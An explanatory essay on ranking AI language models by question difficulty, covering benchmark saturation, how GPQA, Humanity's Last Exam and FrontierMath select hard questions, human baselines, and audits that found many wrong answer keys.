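# Ranking AI models by the difficulty of the questions they can answer

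## Ranking AI models by how hard a question they can answer

Researchers compare AI language models mainly by testing them. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers, so that different people can test different models on it and compare the results. The benchmark's creators supply an answer key, which lists the answers they count as correct. A model's accuracy is the percentage of items on which its answer matches the key. For example, a model that gets 150 of 200 items right has an accuracy of 75%.

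Accuracy gives every question the same weight, but models can also be ranked by how hard a question they can answer. Suppose someone can order a large set of questions from those that nearly everyone can answer to those that only a few specialists in the world can. A model that solves problems most physicists fail would rank far above one that manages school arithmetic but fails at undergraduate physics. Since models miss some easy questions and get some hard ones right, a model's ability is usually defined as the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Several of the best-known tests of recent years, including GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, consist of questions that very few people can answer, and they supply the upper end of the order.

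### MMLU and saturation

The Massive Multitask Language Understanding test, or MMLU, is a convenient example because its useful life is over. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, which students gathered from free online sources such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and three smaller versions did no better than guessing. Crowd workers without special training, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, scored 34.5%. The team estimated that experts would score 89.8%, but this figure is rough because it uses the 95th percentile of real exam-takers where that was available and an educated guess where it was not.

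Scores on MMLU then rose quickly. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports that GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, GPT-4o reached 88.7% in 2024, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without matching some of the wrong answers. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the number. Lee thinks that differences within that range could be random noise. Sampling error alone would not explain them, since the test set has roughly 14,000 questions, which puts the error at about a quarter of a percentage point per score. Faulty answer keys and differences in how each company runs the test are likelier causes. Whatever the cause, a two-point lead on MMLU is no longer a reason to prefer one model to another.

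A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which gives a ratio R. The saturation index, exp(−R²), equals 1 when the top five models have equal scores and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Saturation counts as "high" from an index of 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard errors. Of 60 widely used text benchmarks, 29 reached that threshold.

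The count of 29 is uncertain because it depends on how benchmark size is treated. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test of 10,000 items as if it had 100, which inflates the error and makes top scores look closer together. When they used the full number of items instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, although the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated barely changed. The index can also be high on a test where all the top models do badly. They call this stagnation, and a better model may end it. A human-level score does not amount to saturation either, because models can still differ from one another above that level.

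Very hard questions delay saturation but don't prevent it. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs models on many benchmarks, dropped GPQA Diamond from its combined index in September 2026 because models had saturated it. In its model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

### Four things called difficulty

People use the word "difficulty" for four different measurements: the share of people who succeed, an expert's rating, the time people need, and the share of models that fail. One short question is enough to show that these measurements differ. A sample high school mathematics question printed by Hendrycks and colleagues asks how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100, with 75, 76, 22 and 23 as the options. The answer is 76, because the list includes both ends, but anyone who just subtracts 25 from 100 gets 75, the first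 option.

The published crowd-worker score covers only the whole test, so suppose that 60 of every 100 adults would correctly choose 76. That would make the question moderately difficult for adults in general. Perhaps 98 of every 100 mathematics teachers would get it right, which would make it very easy for them. A success rate is therefore meaningful only when we know which group produced it. Researchers call the measured performance of a stated group a human baseline. On MMLU as a whole, the baseline is about 35% for crowd workers and about 90% for top exam-takers.

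An expert can rate a question's difficulty without any test-takers, by reading the question and assigning it a level. MMLU has a coarse version of this, because some of its subjects are labeled Elementary, High School, College or Professional. The counting question falls under High School, which reflects the kind of course where such questions appear. The label doesn't account for the trap, which is the only hard part of this question.

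The same question is close to trivial when measured by working time, since most people would spend perhaps ten seconds on it. A page of long division would take far longer, though a careful twelve-year-old could finish it without a mistake. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, uses working time as its measure. Timothy B. Lee explains that METR hired programmers and timed them in order to rank models by the length of task they can complete (their time horizon).

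The fourth measurement of an item's difficulty is the proportion of models that answer it correctly, with no data from people. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) reports this proportion for 13,232 MMLU items, using 4,272 models. Fewer than half the models succeed on most high school mathematics items, while more than half succeed on every item in high school government and politics, although both subjects carry the High School label. If the counting question is typical of its subject, it counts as hard on this measure, but it would not be hard for the models of December 2026. A pool of more than 4,000 models must include many small and old ones, and an item's measured difficulty falls whenever stronger models join the pool.

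By these measures, the counting question is middling, school-level, very quick and, for that pool, probably hard. The first three are measures of human difficulty and the fourth is a measure of machine difficulty. Anyone who ranks models by difficulty has to choose one of these measures. An order based on machine difficulty will fit the models' results well because it is derived from them, but it has no link to what people can do. An order based on human difficulty has that link, but it assumes that models tend to fail where people fail. Results on MMLU gave an early reason to doubt this. Nine of GPT-3's ten weakest subjects relied heavily on mathematics or calculation, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that the model could complete a sentence about the order of arithmetic operations but then got (1 + 1) × 2 wrong.

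### Why accuracy alone does not compare models

A difficulty scale is appealing because plain accuracy has two weaknesses. One is that accuracy depends on the mix of questions. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) published results on HLE-Diamond, a version of Humanity's Last Exam with 1,000 questions, of which half test reasoning and half test knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but Opus got 58% of the knowledge questions right and Astra 50%. Overall, Opus leads by 68% to 64%. The two models would have tied on a test of only reasoning questions, and Opus would have led by eight points on a test of only knowledge questions. The test's designers chose the even split, and nothing about the two models determines what the right split would be.

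Changing the mix of questions in a test, for example by adding more programming, can also change which model ranks first. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and publishes separate versions for particular fields. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scores 166 overall to Claude Fable 5.1's 164 and holds the record in mathematics, but scores 164 to Fable's 167 in software engineering.

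Artificial Analysis has run something close to this experiment on its own index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. In early September, its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put that model at 61, five points below Claude Fable 5.1. By late October, the company had replaced or upgraded much of the index and listed Astra second, with Fable 5.1 outside the top three. It had also changed its grading, so the new mix may not account for all of the reversal. The last of these revisions widened the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model, meaning one whose developer lets others download it, from 3 points to 12. Six different models held first place on at least one of the new index's nine tests.

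Even a single benchmark with a fixed set of questions can combine different abilities in one score. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), a statistical audit of the benchmark's questions, finds that the STEM and non-STEM subjects do not measure one interchangeable ability. A model's overall rank follows its accuracy on the non-STEM subjects more closely than its accuracy on the STEM subjects, even when both groups have the same number of questions. Someone who treats the MMLU ranking as a ranking of general intelligence is therefore giving more weight to subjects such as law and history.

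The other weakness is that scores on different tests are not in the same unit. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) reports that the same model scored 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, whose creators had removed questions that leading models could already answer. A reader who knows only that one model scored 85% on MMLU and another scored 10% on Humanity's Last Exam cannot tell which model is better. Subtracting or averaging the percentages does not help, because nobody knows in advance how many points on one test equal one point on the other.

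Running every model on every test would get round this, but in practice many results are missing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) assembled 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is fewer than a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a complete table, even after leaving out models with three results or fewer. Many of the available scores also carry little information. Ho and colleagues point out that the first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath although GPT-2 was substantially more capable, while OpenAI's much later models o1 and o3 would both probably come near 100% on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* also notes that models with widely different abilities get almost the same score when scores are near 0% or near 100%.

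If the difficulty of individual questions or whole benchmarks is known, two models can be placed on one scale even if they never took the same test. Item response theory provides statistical methods for estimating the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together from right and wrong answers, and Ho and colleagues use a related method. Such a scale gives the order of the models and the distances between them, but a single number on it has no meaning by itself. Epoch AI set its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, but it could have chosen other values. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's ability of 2.6 on their original scale is not informative by itself, and they use human working time to interpret it. The strongest argument for measuring difficulty by human performance is that a person who has never seen the test can understand a result such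 as "solves half of the problems that one physicist in ten can solve".

### The leading models in December 2026

Three companies make the strongest publicly available models. On the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second, five points above GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third with 61 when it was released on November 18, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Epoch AI's index has the same top two, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.2 a record 174, up from the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. (Epoch refits the whole scale as results arrive, so GPT-6 Astra's figure here differs from the 166 above.) Other tests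 produce a different order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, though they rate it poor at software engineering. These rankings only compare models with each other. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

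## How questions that few people can answer are written and chosen

Benchmark designers need questions that few people can answer but that still have one correct answer. They need some evidence of both, since people may also get a question wrong because it is ambiguous. GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath use different methods to write and choose their questions, so a "hard" question is somewhat different in each.

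### GPQA

Rein and colleagues introduced GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in 2023. "Google-proof" means that a clever outsider with a search engine should still fail. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions with four options each. People who had or were working towards PhDs in the question's field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they identified in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, nine points better than guessing, although they could use the whole web and spent over 30 minutes per question on average.

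GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, contains the 198 questions for which two independent experts chose the keyed answer and most outsiders to the field did not. Both results are necessary. If outsiders fail after half an hour of searching, the answer is probably not on a web page. But they would also fail if the answer key were wrong, so someone who knows the field has to reach the keyed answer independently.

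This rule means the original test-takers' scores can't be used to measure how hard Diamond is. Both experts got every Diamond question right by definition, and some of those answers must have been lucky, because even a guess is right a quarter of the time. A new group should score lower, as did the experts with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited for *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) to answer Diamond questions as a comparison for its model o1. They scored just under 70%, against 78% for o1, according to a news article excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. Luck in the original selection probably explains part of the drop from 100%. The new experts may also have been less specialised or less motivated, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't state how many there were or how long they had.

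Some newer tests also choose questions that people fail to answer, and apply a stricter rule. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test of web research, first has its question writers attempt ten questions from an earlier test, BrowseComp. They may not give up before two hours, and they must solve at least two of the ten. For each question they write, they document the chain of web pages that leads to the answer. Three other people then try the question using web search, and *LiveBrowseComp* discards it if any of them solves it within 30 minutes, whereas the Diamond rule allows a minority of outsiders to succeed. Half an hour is short for this kind of work, so a patient searcher might still solve many of the remaining questions.

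### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built Humanity's Last Exam by keeping questions that current models got wrong. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, January 2026) describes the process. Nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. Most of the writers were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

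Each submission needed a short, checkable answer and a detailed solution. About a quarter of the final questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest require an exact answer such as a number. Around one in seven questions includes an image. One published example asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

Before anyone reviewed a question, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted it, as did o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no images. A question passed only if every model got it wrong, except that one model could answer a multiple-choice question correctly, since it might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Some of these attempts were probably reworked versions of the same question, because the organisers encouraged question writers to change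 details such as the number of options when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

Human experts with graduate degrees then reviewed submissions they chose in their own fields, and each question received one to three reviews. Under the instructions in the preprint *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers scored each question from 0 to 5 on difficulty and quality, and were supposed to spend three to five minutes on each review. They had to check that the answer made sense, but did not have to solve the question if that would take more than five minutes.

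This round left about 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers and a group of trained reviewers selected the 2,500 public questions and a private set. The private set helps to detect memorisation, since a model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones was probably trained on the public answers. After release, the organisers ran a bounty programme for error reports. They also looked for questions that models could answer only with web search, and removed those that a person could easily find online.

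### Why the filter models start with low scores

Filtering questions against a model lowers that model's score. Suppose a model attempts each of 1,000 candidate questions once. It always gets 100 of them right, gets another 200 right half the time, and never gets the other 700 right, so its accuracy is about 20%. Keeping only the questions it fails removes the 100 it always gets right and about 100 of the 200 it sometimes gets right. About 800 questions remain, and the model can answer only about 100 of them, each half the time. If the same model takes the test again, it will get about 50 right, a score of about 6%, even though the model hasn't changed.

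An equally good model that took no part in the filtering would still score 20% on the remaining 800 questions if its successes were unrelated to the first model's. If it had exactly the same knowledge as the first model, it would also score about 6%. Models share a lot of training data and tend to make similar mistakes, so I expect the real score to fall in between, making the second model look better than the first even though they are equally good.

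The first published scores are compatible with this but don't show how large the effect was. Four of the filter models scored 2.7% (GPT-4o), 4.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 4.6% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 8.0% (o1). Phan and colleagues also tested Grok 2, which was not a filter, and it scored 3.0%. On the questions without images, o1 scored 7.8%, while two other models that had not been filters, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, scored 8.5% and 13.4%. Some of these differences must reflect ability. Isolating the effect of filtering would require running the same models on the unfiltered submissions.

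Humanity's Last Exam acknowledges that its low scores are "partially by design" and warns that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. However, it also includes a chart in which GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro score far lower on the new test than on MMLU, GPQA and a mathematics benchmark, and it presents this as showing that the test is effective. The same four models attempted every question during filtering, so their scores would have been low even if the questions had been easy for people. By contrast, GPT-4's 39% on GPQA Diamond at release was a real finding, because the rule for selecting those questions did not depend on what GPT-4 could do.

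### What "hard for people" rests on

People have tried the GPQA questions under known conditions and mostly failed. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam have not published a human success rate. The closest evidence comes from two audits before release, each of 200 questions, in which students from top US universities solved questions in full. Auditors, question writers and organisers then discussed the disputed answers until they agreed. The published expert disagreement rate of 15.4% concerns the quality of the questions and answer keys, not the share of people who can solve them.

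So the claim that these questions are hard for people rests on the judgment of the specialists who wrote them about their own subjects and of reviewers with graduate degrees, who rated them as difficult, often without solving them. Questions were usually supposed to be at graduate level or above, but reviewers could accept an easier one if the models failed it. Phan and colleagues say they used two rounds of human review because a question might trip up models without testing advanced knowledge. Reviewers in the second round had a separate low score for easy questions that models got wrong.

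The contributor rules for Humanity's Last Exam also allow questions about trivia and local customs, which everyone in one town may know but professors elsewhere would not. One person's score on the whole exam would not be very useful, because it covers over a hundred subjects and an expert in one would presumably fail most of the others. The success rate of specialists on questions from their own field would be more useful, and GPQA has this figure. Without success rates, nobody can rank the questions on Humanity's Last Exam by human difficulty, though most of them are probably very hard for nearly everyone.

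### FrontierMath

FrontierMath relies mainly on expert mathematicians to assess their own and each other's problems, which are original and mostly unpublished. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch sorts the problems into four tiers. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and the fourth as research-level mathematics. Since June 2026, when Epoch corrected errors in a large share of the problems, there have been 295 in the first three tiers and 43 in the fourth.

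Each problem also has a "background rating" for the knowledge it requires, separate from its tier. Of 23 problems that Epoch used in a 2025 contest, eight had a background rating of undergraduate level or below, but only seven were in Tiers 1 and 2. At least one Tier 3 problem therefore required no graduate-level knowledge, so its difficulty must have come from something else, such as the ingenuity of the solution.

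A computer checks the answers. The model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a small Python function that returns its answer, often an integer or a symbolic expression. Each correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit. This makes grading easy and consistent, but it rules out problems that ask for a proof, and a model that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning gets full credit. Epoch has published only twelve of the problems, to keep the rest out of training data. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset of it.

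### A contest between people and a model

Measuring a human baseline for FrontierMath requires people who can attempt the problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports on a contest at MIT with about 40 participants, who either were exceptional undergraduates or had expertise in a relevant subject. They formed eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet and write code, but could not consult generative AI or anyone outside the team. Seven problems were general and accessible to a strong undergraduate, and the other sixteen were in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. The winning team received $1,000, the second- and third-place teams received smaller prizes, and other participants received $150.

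The average team solved 19% of the 23 problems and OpenAI's o4-mini-medium solved 22%, a difference of less than one problem. The standard error of the model's score is about nine percentage points, which is too large to tell which was better. The model solved only problems that at least one team also solved.

The human figure also changes a great deal with the method of counting:

| Method of counting | Human teams | o4-mini-medium |
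|---|---|---|
| Average team, all 23 problems | 19% | 22% |
| Solved by at least one team, all 23 problems | about 35% | 22% |
| Average team, weighted to match the tiers of the full benchmark | about 30% | about 37% |
| Solved by at least one team, with the same weighting | 52% | about 37% |
| Average team, the 8 problems with undergraduate background or below | about 50% | about 50% |
| Solved by at least one team, the same 8 problems | 75% | about 50% |

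No team had experts in all four advanced subjects, and counting a problem as solved if any team solved it corrects for this. But it also gives people eight attempts at each problem and the model only one. Epoch AI therefore estimates human performance on the contest problems at about 20–30%, between the two figures.

The weighting is less convincing. Tier 3 problems made up 70% of the contest but only 40% of the benchmark at that time, so Epoch gave more weight to the lower tiers. The contest's three Tier 2 problems account for 40% of the weighted score, so each is worth about 13 points. The same method predicts that o4-mini-medium would score about 37% on the full benchmark, but it scored 19%. Epoch suspects that the contest's Tier 1 and 2 problems were easier than the usual ones in those tiers. If the method inflated the human scores by the same factor, correcting for it would lower the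 weighted 30% and 52% to about 15% and 27%. Nobody knows whether it did, so Epoch's overall estimate of 30–50% for the human baseline is uncertain.

There is very little evidence about the harder mathematics. Together, the eight teams solved about eight problems, six of which were rated as requiring undergraduate background or less. They solved two of the fifteen problems that required more advanced knowledge.

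A team of five had only 22.5 working hours in total for 23 problems, or about an hour per problem, although Epoch thinks a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours. Epoch acknowledges that people would probably have done better with more time. The organisers also chose participants who were easy to recruit, largely from Boston's mathematical community, which has few specialists in analysis.

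### How to measure people fairly

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, a report that uses a human baseline should at least state how much time people had and what resources they could use. For full credit, it should also explain what motivated them to do well. The reasoning, which draws partly on work by K. Wei and colleagues, is that people can underperform for lack of time, tools or incentives, just as a model can underperform in a careless test. A baseline that is too low makes the model look more capable, and therefore more dangerous, than it is. Epoch's account of its contest covers all of these points, while OpenAI's account of its GPQA experts covers almost none.

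Researchers can improve human performance on a test by spending more on the participants. For *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in designing experiments, researchers recruited 24 experts with research experience related to their tasks and paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant, and the best attempt became the baseline. This should produce a much stronger baseline than an afternoon contest. But taking the best attempt raises the human score, just as counting a success by any team does on FrontierMath, so the baseline represents the best of a small group rather than a typical expert.

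Papers also disagree about who should represent people in general. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, under the same conditions as the model. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) objects that human baselines can imply that a standard human ability exists. Its ethics statement notes that even the whole world population is an awkward reference group, because it includes babies and people with cognitive decline, whose inclusion would make "human level" easier for AI to reach.

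A more basic problem with using a representative sample for the hardest questions is that almost everyone in it would fail. If one adult in 1,000 can solve a problem, a random sample of 1,000 adults has a 37% chance of containing nobody who can. Testing such a sample could not show whether a few thousand people can solve a problem or nobody can. Designers therefore have to test specialists, and the samples are so small because specialists are few and expensive.

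### The supply of question writers

The same specialists have to write the questions, and Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that these specialists are becoming a bottleneck. Let c be the ability of the best models and θ the difficulty of a question. Like a whole benchmark, a question separates those models poorly if it is far too easy or far too hard for them, so it is most useful when θ is close to c. As models improve, designers need questions with a higher θ. Let C(θ) be the minimum cost of producing a question of that difficulty. If C rises with θ, replacing an exhausted benchmark costs more each time. If C is also convex, meaning that its slope increases, each equal increase in difficulty adds more to the cost than the one before.

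Esposito and Zhang expect the curve to be convex because very few people have the right combination of skills. A good question writer needs deep knowledge of a field, judgment that can't be reduced to rules, and an understanding of how models fail and how to design a test. They think 10,000 less expert writers can't replace 100 excellent ones, since the larger group would mostly produce more easy or medium questions.

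Esposito and Zhang's evidence comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation. It covers more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average 15–25% more per hour than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after controlling for field, credentials and experience. The gap remained large when they also controlled for how long the tasks took. This is decent evidence that harder evaluation work pays better, but weaker evidence for the convex cost curve, which their model assumes from the start. The data also isn't specifically about writing benchmark questions. Micro1 makes money by supplying experts, so it benefits if people believe experts are scarce.

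The amounts organisers have paid for questions roughly fit the argument. The $500,000 prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam comes to $200 per public question. For a later collection of mathematics problems, InsideHook's *30 Mathematicians Took on AI in a Battle for the Ages* reports an offer of $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve. Thirty mathematicians spent a weekend in California trying to write such problems and came up with ten. The two amounts aren't strictly comparable, because contributors to Humanity's Last Exam were also working for co-authorship and covered many fields besides mathematics.

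In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a speaker argues that AI systems still can't do plenty of things, and that it is fine if testing costs more. The speaker's example is GPQA, which needed many experts to write and review it but took about two years to saturate, even though a new generation of reasoning models arrived in that time.

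## Wrong answer keys in very hard tests

The harder a question is, the fewer people can tell whether its answer key is right. Almost any adult can check the key to the question about the numbers from 25 to 100. Checking a FrontierMath problem properly means solving it, which can take a specialist hours or days. A reviewer who only reads the official solution may overlook the same step its writer did. Auditors have found much higher error rates in Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath than the roughly 6.5% in MMLU.

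### How filtering collects wrong keys

Filtering out questions that models can already answer makes the problem of wrong answer keys worse. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong, and the question stays in the test as if it were too hard for the model. The filter removes such a question only when a model makes the same mistake as the question's writer.

Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys. If the filter models all fail on 10% of the correctly keyed questions and 95% of the wrongly keyed ones, then 95 correctly keyed questions and 47 or 48 wrongly keyed ones pass the filter. Wrong keys therefore rise from 5% of submitted questions to a third of accepted ones.

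Let w be the share of submissions with wrong keys, f the chance that a wrongly keyed question passes the filter, and s the chance that a sound question passes. By Bayes' rule, the share of accepted questions with wrong keys is wf / (wf + (1−w)s), which here is 0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.095), or one third. Better filter models lower s but leave f close to 1. If only 2% of sound questions passed, 71% of accepted questions would have wrong keys.

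For Humanity's Last Exam, about 19% of the logged attempts passed the filter. If 5% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and 95% of those passed, about a quarter of the questions that reached the human reviewers had wrong answer keys. The 5% is a guess, and the reviewers must have caught some of the errors.

GPQA Diamond's rule has the opposite effect, because two experts must independently choose the keyed answer. If each expert chooses a correct key 70% of the time and a wrong one 15% of the time, both will agree with 49% of the correct keys but only about 2% of the wrong ones, so well under 1% of the accepted questions would be faulty. The real share is probably higher, because experts in the same field can share a misconception.

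### What wrong keys do to scores

Let e be the share of questions with wrong keys, a the model's true accuracy, and g the chance that it matches a wrong key. The model's observed accuracy is then (1−e)a + eg. If 30% of the keys are wrong and models never match them, a perfect model scores 70%, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 66.5%, and one with 85% scores 59.5%.

The gap between the two models shrinks from 10 points to 7, but the better one still leads. Both models fail every wrongly keyed question, so those questions don't help rank them. A 2,500-question test with 30% wrong keys therefore ranks them about as well as a 1,750-question test with no wrong keys.

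Wrong keys do more harm to conclusions about the hardest questions. The 95% model is marked wrong on 33.5% of this test, and about nine in ten of those misses come from wrong keys. Ranking the questions by how many models fail them will therefore put the faulty ones near the top. A list of "problems no model can solve" may be mostly questions with wrong keys, especially once models are strong.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

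*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors when it tried its agent on the exam's chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse then audited the 321 text-only questions in those subjects. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that it used its open-source agent Crow together with independent experts. Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% of the official answers (margin of error 3.7 points) and supported around 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

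A conflict with the literature doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, since published papers can be mistaken or contradict each other. Chemistry and biology may have more disputed facts than other subjects, so the 29% shouldn't be applied to the whole exam. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models would fail. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also points to the few minutes reviewers spent on each question.

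*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes a lower estimate from the exam's organisers, who put expert disagreement at 18% on a health-focused subset. The rate rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert makes a question count as disputed, a rule the organisers consider close to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore comes from how many experts have to object. Even 18% is nearly three times MMLU's error rate.

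In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, checked all 2,500 public questions. Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and its written solution separately, and several leading models made eight attempts at it. In-house experts then weighed this evidence and accepted 668 questions unchanged. When a question looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections that had to preserve what the question was meant to test, and in-house experts chose or combined them. This produced another 1,143 usable questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or because nobody available knew enough to decide.

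Eight models scored 7–10 points higher on average on the cleaned version. On questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, they gained 30–40 points. If scores on the other questions stayed about the same, those faulty questions must make up between a sixth and a third of the cleaned test. That roughly matches the other estimates but is much less than the share of questions Zhai and colleagues revised. Many of the revisions therefore probably affected only the written solution, which isn't used in scoring.

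Some of the gain may come from how the audit worked. When auditors use models' answers to find wrong keys, they are more likely to notice a wrong key that models contradict than one that models happen to match. Correcting only the keys that models contradict raises scores. Zhai and colleagues guard against this by leaving the final decision to human experts, but those experts had seen the models' answers.

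Agreement among models has been a good way to find wrong answer keys on an easier test, MMLU. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a study by Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder, who ran twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. Of the 69 disputed keys, 63 were wrong, and the answer the models shared was right in 61 cases. The method should be less reliable on questions that are hard for the models, because the answer they share is more likely to be wrong.

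Cleaning also changes what a test covers. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can agree on an answer more easily. Faulty questions from other subjects went into the uncertain set, so the cleaned exam gives those subjects less weight.

FutureHouse released its own smaller, vetted set. Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond in its combined index, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the original exam among its legacy tests. All of HLE-Diamond's questions have open answers, and a language model judges whether each answer is equivalent to the key. HLE-Diamond is split evenly between reasoning and knowledge questions, so its scores aren't comparable with those on the original exam.

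High scores limit how many keys can be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on HLE-Diamond's reasoning questions, so at most 22% of those keys can be wrong, unless the models gave the same wrong answers as some keys. The limit is looser for the knowledge questions, where both models scored lower.

### The FrontierMath audit

Epoch AI at first greatly underestimated the number of errors in FrontierMath. When it had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time, about 1 in 20 needed correction. In October 2025, its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put the known uncorrected errors at 2% of problems and assumed a 10% error rate to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was 42%, and it released a corrected version 2 on June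 12.

The changelog from Epoch AI gives the number of problems corrected and removed, from which the error rates follow:

| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | Problems in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |

Tier 4's error rate was no higher than that of the easier tiers, so difficulty alone doesn't predict errors within this benchmark. Perhaps mathematicians took more care over the hardest problems. However, Epoch had to remove 14% of the problems in Tier 4 and less than 2% of those in the other tiers, which suggests that errors in the hardest problems were more difficult to fix.

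Bogaart and colleagues describe the errors as small but critical. For example, one published sample problem was worded incorrectly, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, several models had correctly answered the problem as worded rather than the one its author intended. A reviewer who knows what the author meant can easily miss such a mistake, but a model has only the text to work from. This may be part of why the AI-assisted review found so many errors that the human reviewers had missed.

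The errors also distorted Epoch's estimate of what models could do. By October 2025, models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once. After allowing 10% for errors, Epoch judged that about 20% of the benchmark was probably out of reach for models at the time. But the unsolved 43% was barely larger than the 42% that turned out to have errors. The two groups weren't identical, and models may have matched the keys of some faulty problems, but many of the problems that looked out of reach were probably just faulty.

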